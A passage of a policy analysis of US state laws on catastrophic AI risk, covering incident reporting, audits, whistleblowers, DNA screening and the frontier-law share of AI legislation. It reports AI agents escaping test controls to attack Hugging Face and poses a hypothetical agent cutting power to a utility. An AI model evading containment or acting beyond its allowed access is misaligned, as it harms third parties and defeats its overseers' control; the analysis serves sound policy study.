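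Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign government would be extremely serious, but none of the three laws would require the developer to report it unless someone was hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer chooses what the framework says on each subject, so one company could treat a model as dangerous when it helps a beginner plan a biological attack, another only when it helps a trained biologist, and both could comply.

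The developer must follow its framework but can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework would hinder a release could therefore loosen it, release the model the same day and publish the change and justification four weeks later.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The state may therefore learn what a company found only when the public does. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

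These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models that it uses internally, a large developer sends the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months. The summaries are valuable because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public may not know that the model exists.

The main differences between the laws appear below, based on the statutory texts in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

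| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
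| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or another schedule that the agency accepts |
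| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| First public summary of incidents | Due from January 1, 2027 | Due from January 1, 2028 | Due by January 1, 2029 |

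Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws let only the attorney general sue for these penalties, and they penalize large developers for the same failures. Illinois also penalizes them for skipping the audit.

Illinois requires transparency reports from the start of 2027 but does not require developers to have a framework until 2028, even though the reports must summarize risk assessments carried out under that framework. This gap will matter little in practice, since California already requires frameworks from the same companies.

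### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside senior management who know that a company is ignoring its framework. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. In California, an employee who sues can recover attorney's fees. If an employee there shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

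SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company broke SB 53 can rely on California's general whistleblower law. If the same engineer reports a grave danger that breaks no law, they may not be protected by either law. The special protection also excludes contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models, because they are not employees.

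Along with its new rules, Illinois amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which bans retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has violated SB 315. SB 315 creates no right to sue, so an employee who wants to sue will probably have to use the Whistleblower Act.

### What the Illinois audit will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

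The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries on internal use and false statements. The auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time, because the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. However, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

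Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to release a model only after two executives approve the results. The auditor could examine the test records, compare the dates of approval and release, and ask whether either executive has ever refused. Even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model, the company could pass the audit, because the act does not require the auditor to judge whether a framework is good enough.

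The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature.

These rules leave the auditor with a familiar conflict of interest. The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Auditors have few potential clients, so losing one would hurt their business. Illinois neither licenses auditors nor requires developers to change them after a set number of years. The act does not specify whether a firm that earns consulting fees from a developer has a "financial interest" in it.

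Auditors have a right to see all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may restrict note-taking and copying and may require auditors to work on its premises. These limits protect against leaks of very sensitive information, but they make technical claims harder to check, since a specialist may want to rerun a test or compare thousands of records.

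Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The act also allows the developer to redact the report when officials ask to see it, so the people who enforce the law may see no more of it than the public does unless they obtain the full report through an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

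It is also uncertain who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the act describes a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but few understand frontier models. The small organizations that evaluate these models have little experience with formal audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start allows about a year and a half to build the expertise. California's abandoned draft would have allowed more than four years.

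### A blackout under the three laws

A hypothetical case shows how the laws would work together. In February 2028, a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from an electric utility in Illinois and leaves it to work alone for two days. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large developer. It breaks into the utility's control system and cuts off the power, and the cold seriously injures 60 people. The developer learns what happened at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 7.

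A cyberattack that causes a blackout in Illinois would qualify as a reportable incident under all three states' laws if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight and it contributed to serious injuries to more than 50 people. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so the developer of a widely available model would have to report the Illinois blackout to New York as well.

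The developer must report to the new office in New York, and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, February 10. California's deadline is February 22. If the power is still off and people are in imminent danger, all three laws give the developer only 24 hours, until Tuesday morning, to alert an appropriate authority. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, so the offices that oversee AI might not learn of the incident until later.

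Small changes to the story would change the result.

| What happened | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacks alone and 60 people suffer serious injuries | Yes | An autonomous cyberattack with more than 50 casualties |
| The model writes the malicious code, but the criminal directs the attack, and 60 people suffer serious injuries | Probably not | A human oversaw the attack, and the model did not help with one of the listed weapons |
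| The agent attacks alone and causes $200 million in damage, but nobody is hurt | Probably not | The harm is below both thresholds |
| The agent escapes the developer's control during internal use, cuts off the power, and one hospital patient dies | Yes | Loss of control caused a death, and one is enough |

The second case is the most troubling because a criminal could plausibly use AI this way and the injuries are just as bad. The laws count help with a biological weapon as a qualifying cause, but not help with a cyberattack. The third case is less clear than the table suggests. A state could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized even if the damage was smaller than it might have been, but the more natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the threshold. The cost of a blackout is also hard to measure by this standard because lost sales and wages may not count as property damage.

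A developer could also dispute whether the attack was foreseeable, since the definition covers only foreseeable risks. This argument would be weak if the developer's own framework discusses cyberattacks by autonomous agents.

Officials in all three states must review each incident report. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue. In California and New York, a different office receives it and must decide whether to pass it on. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a state that has no frontier safety law but where a utility runs the same kind of equipment.

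The penalties depend on what the developer promised in its framework. If the framework required monitoring for cyberattacks and the company switched it off to save money, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million across the three states. If the company followed its framework and reported on time, it would owe nothing under the three laws, however poor the framework was. Prosecutors could still charge the attacker, and victims could sue the developer under existing negligence law, which the acts leave in place.

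No provision lets the three offices order the developer to take the model offline while they investigate.

### Whether a state can block a release

New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without registering. To register, a developer only has to state who it is, who owns it, where its offices are and whom officials can contact, and pay its share of the program's costs. It does not have to show that any model is safe, and neither act lets the state refuse a complete filing because a model is too dangerous, as a licensing system might. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes.

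If a developer's framework promises not to release a model with certain capabilities, breaking that promise violates the law. This gives legal force to commitments that used to depend on a company's goodwill and reputation. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. To limit vagueness, New York's act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that doesn't appear in the California and Illinois laws.

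The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The fine alone would not deter a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release. Damage to the company's reputation and lawsuits that use a proven violation as evidence would probably matter more.

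New York has the most room to go further without a new law. Its office can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The act gives weak support for this, because the additional requirements it mentions all concern information. A rule on how developers must build their models would invite a lawsuit arguing that the office had exceeded its powers, so a kill switch would probably need new legislation.

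### Compliance and the case against OpenAI

Outsiders can check part of a company's compliance with SB 53 by reading its framework and transparency reports. They cannot see incident reports or summaries on internal use, which are exempt from California's public records law. There is no public count of the incidents developers reported in the law's first year, because the state's first anonymized summaries, one on incidents and one on whistleblower reports, are not due until January 2027.

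An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

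Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called that a mistake. The definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. The agents acted alone and escaped their developer's control, two of the three causes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But no injuries were reported, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. The provision on deceptive models does not require an injury, but the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that their conduct revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

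Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, redacted documents and other public material (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Before the suit, OpenAI had said that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

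Xinhua and Smalley describe the case as resting on older law, namely the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither mentions a claim for SB 53's own penalties. The older laws have some advantages for the state because Bonta does not have to prove a catastrophic risk, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. But the penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum.

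New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier safety laws until January 2027. New York has opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The arguments over transparency

AEI argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Safety tests written into law in 2024 would probably be irrelevant to today's models. Companies know more than officials about which safeguards work, and published frameworks let researchers compare them and give legislators evidence for later rules. The shared wording also keeps costs down. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as following one regulatory template,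 so a developer can reuse much of its work in all three states.

Transparency laws also have a political argument in their favor, which the veto of SB 1047 supports. If stricter bills keep failing, the alternative may be no law at all.

Critics reply that transparency is worth little if nobody checks what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Illinois audit partly addresses the lack of verification, but it checks only whether companies follow their plans, not whether the plans are adequate.

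The OpenAI case is the critics' best evidence, although the state's allegations are unproven. Transparency is supposed to give officials early warning, which they need when a company loses control of its agents dozens of times. Yet none of the three laws clearly requires a report when agents escape and nobody is hurt. California learned the higher number through an investigation it opened after an attack had become public.

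States could fix this without setting any safety standard. They could require developers to report every serious loss of control, even if it injured no one, and let officials see the full audit report. Both changes fit the argument for starting with transparency, since they would give states better information and leave developers to choose their own safeguards.

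## Other state laws that bear on catastrophic risk

A state can reduce catastrophic risk without regulating how AI companies manage their models. For example, it can make the DNA of a dangerous virus harder to buy, which would hinder someone who got advice from a chatbot. A count limited to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois misses such measures. Including every law with some connection to disasters would be too broad, because building codes would qualify.

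A reasonable test is to include a law if there is a specific mechanism by which it could plausibly lower the chance or size of a mass-casualty event involving AI, and if the law's text or legislative record supports that mechanism. Requiring this support keeps researchers from crediting a law with a purpose its drafters never had. The law does not have to mention AI or have preventing catastrophe as its main aim.

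### Screening DNA orders in California

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies or buy a benchtop machine to make it themselves. Someone planning a biological attack could use either route to get genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. California AB 1864, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, tries to prevent this. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), companies may not make the DNA or the machines in California, or sell them to customers there, unless they follow a 2024 federal screening framework and post a public statement that they do.

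The California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) explains how the framework applies to an order for DNA:

1. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases. If the closest match is a pathogen or toxin that federal rules control, the company treats it as a "sequence of concern", unless the same sequence also occurs in something unregulated.
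2. For such an order, the company checks that the customer belongs to a legitimate life-science institution and has a legitimate need for the material.
3. The company reports orders that appear illegitimate.
4. It keeps records of its orders and protects its computer systems.

Manufacturers of benchtop machines must also check their buyers. A man with little training who planned an attack with a chatbot's help would still need the material, and a company that screened his order would ask which laboratory he worked for. This check works whichever model he used, including a small or foreign one that no frontier safety law covers.

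AB 1864 easily passes the test because its legislative record ties it closely to AI, although the statute never mentions AI. The committee cited evidence that AI reduces the expertise needed to make biological weapons, including a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. The federal framework came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Two AI policy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, Anthropic supported it, and the Governor of California announced it as part of a package of AI laws.

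How much it will help depends on the companies that don't screen today. According to figures the committee cites, members of an industry group that has agreed to screen orders account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, but only 69 of more than 700 providers and manufacturers have confirmed that they screen, and an attacker would look for one of the others. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium also tested companies by ordering dangerous sequences and found that neither membership in the industry group nor a public promise to screen reliably prevented shipments to fraudulent firms or home addresses.

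AB 1864 also relies on companies' own statements, but a company that posts a statement without following the framework now breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, or about $1.8 million for a full year. California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing an earlier version of the bill would eventually cost $2.3 million a year, including $1 million for outside consultants.

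Until October 13, 2027, companies have to screen only sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. The minimum then drops to 50, and companies must also consider whether a customer's separate orders could be joined into something dangerous. The act is tied to the 2024 framework, so California will not automatically adopt a better federal standard later. The act also does not apply when a company in Texas sells to a customer in Nevada. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) concluded that the bill should survive a challenge under the Constitution's Commerce Clause because it treats companies inside and outside California alike.

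### Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers

Connecticut's 2026 omnibus law resembles the frontier safety laws more closely, since one section explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous internal channel by January 1, 2027 for reports from employees who assess a model's dangers. Developers must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with anyone accused in a report. A director who learns from a report that the company skipped a safety test could delay the model's release.

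The section also bars company rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation against safety employees who report a catastrophic danger. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* (2026) describes this as a ban on retaliation itself. Legislators probably intended such a ban, but a company that fired someone without relying on any rule, policy or contract could argue that the text does not cover the firing.

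The maximum penalty under Connecticut's law is only $1,000 per violation. A court order would worry a developer more, because the attorney general can ask for one and the company cannot have it suspended during an appeal. New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. Connecticut's law could fill that gap if it applies to employees who work in other states, but it is unclear whether it does.

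The section clearly passes the test, even though Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk omits a model escaping control, which is one of the three causes in California's law. An employee's report about an escaped model would therefore qualify only if one of the other two causes also applied.

### Liability for autonomous AI in California

Under California AB 316, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the law took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that expects to pay for harm its AI agents cause has more reason to test them and limit their access to other systems, and those precautions could prevent a disaster.

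The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) relies on this argument about incentives. It also mentions cascading failures in critical infrastructure and quotes a warning that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". The bill's sponsors, a children's advocacy group and a social media safety group, were more concerned with everyday harm, especially to children.

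If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the attack it suffered in July 2026, AB 316 would bar OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that its agents had acted on their own. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that Hugging Face's own security was partly to blame. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, but an amendment described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) expressly allows it.

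AB 316 only narrowly passes the test, because its effect is probably small. The committee found no defendant who had won with the defense that the act bans. Its one example was Air Canada, which argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and still had to pay a passenger $812. Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage far exceeds what it could pay.

### What Montana removed from its infrastructure law

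The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, had a much clearer mechanism. It covered critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI. Operators would have needed to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and review it every year. If the AI at a water treatment plant began adding the wrong dose of a chemical, staff could have taken over before many people drank the water.

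Legislators removed all of these duties before passing the bill. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) only requires the operator to write a "reasonable" risk management policy after the system is in use. The policy must consider a recognized standard but need not include a way to return the system to human control. The act sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it.

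Some descriptions of the law still reflect the original bill. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) says the enacted law includes annual reviews and a fallback to human control. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) lists the law under a title that mentions "requiring shutdowns".

The remaining duty may not apply to the most dangerous systems. The Montana Legislature's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) includes power plants, dams, water treatment plants and chemical factories among critical facilities. But the duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 act used the same term for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court read it that way, the law would not cover software that opens the gates of a dam.

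SB 212 fails the test because its text does not require operators to plan for a return to human control and, according to the record, legislators removed that requirement. A careful operator may still make such a plan.

The rest of the act makes regulation harder. Under its "right to compute", government may restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act's non-exhaustive list of such interests includes fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, but not dangerous models. State agencies and cities are bound by the act, though a future legislature could override it with a new statute. Right-to-compute provisions clearly fail the test, but MultiState includes them in its count of AI laws.

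### Utilities, data centers and legal personhood

Nevada AB 325 does more than Montana's law to keep a person in charge. According to MultiState's summary, it bars public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to reduce or shut off service in response to a disaster or emergency. A mistaken power cut during a heat wave in Las Vegas could kill many people, and an employee who must approve the cut may catch the mistake. As with other rules on human review, approval could become a formality. It could also delay a cutoff that would prevent a wildfire. Still, the law addresses a decision on which many lives can depend, and it passes narrowly.

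Data center laws do not bear on catastrophic risk. Brennen describes the 2026 laws as dealing with electricity rates, energy and water use, and taxes. Idaho, for instance, limited the sources from which data centers may buy cooling water. Legislators in Maine and New York passed moratoriums on construction. Maine's governor vetoed that state's moratorium, and New York's was awaiting the governor's decision in July. In principle, a state could slow the development of dangerous models by limiting the computing power available to train them, but even a moratorium would mostly move construction to another state, and a model trained there would be just as dangerous.

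Bans on legal personhood for AI bear less clearly on catastrophic risk. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted them between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws stop government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. One of supporters' aims is to keep humans accountable for harm, which is also the purpose of AB 316. But AB 316 removes an argument that companies could already make in court, while a personhood ban matters only if a government body would otherwise treat an AI system as a person.

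The bans could become more important if AI systems might otherwise own money and sign contracts with no human behind them, since such systems would be harder to stop. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies the main motives for the bans as religious belief, human accountability and child safety, and does not list this concern among them. The bans fail the test without better support in the record.

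### A wider or a narrower test

A wider test would count any law that makes a disaster less likely or less deadly, whatever its drafters intended. The best argument for this test is that the frontier safety laws are weak, while disease surveillance and security rules for water systems protect people even if a developer's safety plan is poor. A state that focused on these measures could be safer than California and still have no laws that count under the narrower test.

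A researcher can easily think of plausible ways for a law to reduce catastrophic risk. For example, a ban on election deepfakes might prevent a war by stopping a fake video of a president announcing an attack. A count that accepted such reasoning would depend mostly on which mechanisms the researcher thought of. Counting this broadly would also mean adding a great many health and infrastructure laws that nobody calls AI laws to the total used for comparison. A narrower test could count only laws that name catastrophic risk from AI, which other researchers could easily repeat. But it would exclude AB 1864, which can stop a dangerous shipment, something no frontier safety law does.

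### Laws to use as numerators

The direct group contains three laws and the indirect group four, for a total of seven. Connecticut's law is in the indirect group because catastrophic risk takes up only a few of its 74 pages. Counting provisions instead of whole laws would move it to the direct group, which would then have four. A slightly broader test would include Montana's SB 212 and raise the overall total to eight. Trackers may leave out AB 1864 because its text does not mention AI, so a percentage that counts it in the numerator may need it added to the denominator too. A full search of state biosecurity and infrastructure laws would probably find more indirect ones.

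| Group | Law | Enacted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | California SB 53 | 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Direct | New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Direct | Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| Indirect | Connecticut's omnibus law | 2026 | Employees can report catastrophic dangers |
| Indirect | California AB 1864 | 2026 | Companies screen DNA orders and customers |
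| Indirect | California AB 316 | 2025 | Companies cannot blame autonomous AI in court |
| Indirect | Nevada AB 325 | 2025 | A person decides on emergency utility cutoffs |
| Excluded | Montana SB 212 | 2025 | No required fallback to human control, and no penalty |
| Excluded | Right-to-compute provisions | Various | They make regulation harder |
| Excluded | Data center laws | Various | They concern costs, resources and taxes |
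| Excluded | Bans on AI personhood | Various | Little effect on what companies do now |

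## Calculating the frontier-risk share

Frontier safety laws make up about 1% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 and 2026, and about 7% of those that place duties on private companies. Adding the indirect laws, such as California's rules on DNA orders, roughly doubles most of these figures.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

On November 21, 2025, MultiState listed 136 AI laws enacted that year, of which only California's SB 53 was a frontier safety law, a share of 0.7%. New York enacted a second, the RAISE Act, on December 19, according to Orrick. New York University counted 159 laws for the full year, which makes the share 2 of 159, or 1.3%. MultiState's full-year total of 144 gives 1.4%. The increase from 0.7% to 1.3% therefore comes from the RAISE Act, and the two trackers' different definitions of an AI law hardly affect the result.

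The Future of Privacy Forum lists 27 laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private developers and deployers. The same two frontier safety laws make up 7.4% of that much narrower list.

For 2026, Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1, none of them about frontier safety. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a frontier safety law, five days later. Including it makes the frontier-risk share 1 of 110, or 0.9%. This slightly overstates the share because it leaves out any other AI laws that governors signed in those five days.

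No tracker has published a total for all of 2026. The estimate of 147 laws, based on the pace of late 2025, would put the frontier-risk share at 0.7%. California's autumn laws mostly add to the total. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills on workplace surveillance, clinical software, advertising, chatbots and audits. The Governor of California also announced new laws on watermarks, digital replicas and lawyers' use of AI. None of these is a frontier safety law. The share would not change much even if the estimate of 147 were far too high or too low. It would be 0.8% if the second half of the year brought only 20 laws, and 0.5% if it brought 80.

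| Laws in the count | Period | Frontier safety laws | Share | With indirect laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI laws, MultiState | 2025, to November 21 | 1 of 136 | 0.7% | 3 of 136 | 2.2% |
| All AI laws, MultiState | 2025 | 2 of 144 | 1.4% | 4 of 144 | 2.8% |
| All AI laws, Brennen | 2025 | 2 of 159 | 1.3% | 4 of 159 | 2.5% |
| All AI laws, Brennen, plus Illinois | 2026, to July 6 | 1 of 110 | 0.9% | 2 of 110 | 1.8% |
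| All AI laws, estimate | 2026 | 1 of 147 | 0.7% | 3 of 147 | 2.0% |
| All AI laws, Brennen, plus Illinois | January 2025 to July 6, 2026 | 3 of 269 | 1.1% | 6 of 269 | 2.2% |
| All AI laws, Hayden | 2023–2025 | 2 of 276 | 0.7% | 4 of 276 | 1.4% |
| Private-sector mandates, MultiState | 2025 | 2 of 28 | 7.1% | 4 of 28 | 14.3% |
| Rules for developers or deployers, Hayden | 2023–2025 | 2 of 33 | 6.1% | 4 of 33 | 12.1% |
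| Laws affecting private companies, Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 2 of 27 | 7.4% | 4 of 27 | 14.8% |

The table assumes that MultiState's full-year figures include the RAISE Act. The columns with indirect laws also assume that every tracker lists California's AB 316 and Nevada's AB 325, although this is confirmed only for MultiState, by its published list. If a tracker left out both, adding them to its total would lower the share by at most one percentage point. The same applies to California's AB 1864.

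### How far the choices matter

The frontier-risk share depends most on the choice of denominator. Counting only private-sector mandates raises the share about fivefold in MultiState's figures for 2025. Three trackers with different methods put the frontier-risk share of these mandates between 6% and 7.5%, although two cover three years and one covers a single year.

Other choices affect the share less. Including data center laws would lower the New York University figure for 2025 from 1.3% to 1.0%. Using Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's count of roughly 100 new laws that year would instead raise it to 2%.

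The numerator is also open to dispute. Engine describes Connecticut's 2026 omnibus law as regulating frontier developers, and counting it as a frontier safety law would give 2 of 110 for early 2026, or 1.8%. Two other California laws from 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognized system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale. They would belong with the indirect laws if their text or legislative record tied the audits to catastrophic risk. Counting both would raise the estimate for 2026 from 2.0% to 3.4%.

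There are too few frontier safety laws for the yearly figures to show a trend. The share appears to fall by almost half between 2025 and 2026 only because two states enacted such laws in 2025 and one did in 2026.

The best figure depends on the question. The best measure of the share of legislatures' AI output that directly concerns catastrophic risk is 2 of 159, because it covers a full year and a wide range of subjects. For a company that wants to know how much of its new legal burden concerns catastrophe, 2 of 28 is a better starting point. The figures that include indirect laws suit someone looking for every AI law that might make a disaster less likely, though a fuller search would probably raise them.

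### Other ways to weigh the laws

In a count of private-sector mandates, a rule for food delivery apps still counts as much as SB 53. One remedy is to count only laws that bind developers. SB 53 is one of ten such laws on MultiState's November list, or 10%. Adding the RAISE Act brings the frontier-risk share to 2 of 11, or 18%. Only four laws on the list, including SB 53, place broad mandates on developers. In a group that small, one coding decision can change the share substantially. Moving Texas HB 149 to the government-use category, for example, would raise SB 53's share from 25% to 33%.

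Counting the companies that each law covers gives the opposite impression. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026. By this measure, Maryland's rules for health insurers could easily outweigh SB 53. But a law on catastrophic risk only needs to cover the companies that could cause a catastrophe.

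The frontier safety laws do much better on that test. According to Crowell & Moring, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. However, the most important duties do not apply to startups with little revenue, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American office or assets.

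Market share is a third measure. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the U.S. population but 40% of the national AI market. The 40% figure helps in judging whether a company could afford to leave these states, and few could. But it understates the laws' reach, because a developer publishes one safety framework for its models, and people in other states can read it too.

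Ranking laws by maximum penalty gives different results depending on whether one counts a single violation or the total a company could owe. A first violation of a frontier safety law can cost $1 million, compared with $500 under California's law on automated dismissals. Minnesota's ban on AI nudification has a lower maximum than the frontier safety laws, at $500,000 per violation. But a popular image generator could violate the ban thousands of times in a week, while a frontier developer has only a few documents to publish and reports to file, so a company could owe far more under the ban than under SB 53. Courts have put the ban on hold, so its penalties currently have little effect.

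Ranking the laws by the strength of their duties would favor the frontier safety laws least. Several narrow-harm laws forbid a practice outright. Texas SB 815 bars firms that review medical claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, and Nevada AB 406 bars AI from providing mental health care. SB 53, by contrast, does not forbid any model or set a minimum level of safety.

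International comparisons support the same conclusion. CSIS found that the European Union's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. It also found that the state laws share four core duties with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024.

### The argument from national reach

Supporters of the frontier safety laws can object that the 1% share badly understates the laws' importance. A single law in a large state can bind every leading developer, and a company will usually find it easier to follow one set of procedures everywhere than a separate set for one state. Crowell & Moring describes the three states' laws as an emerging de facto national framework. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to align with the three states' requirements.

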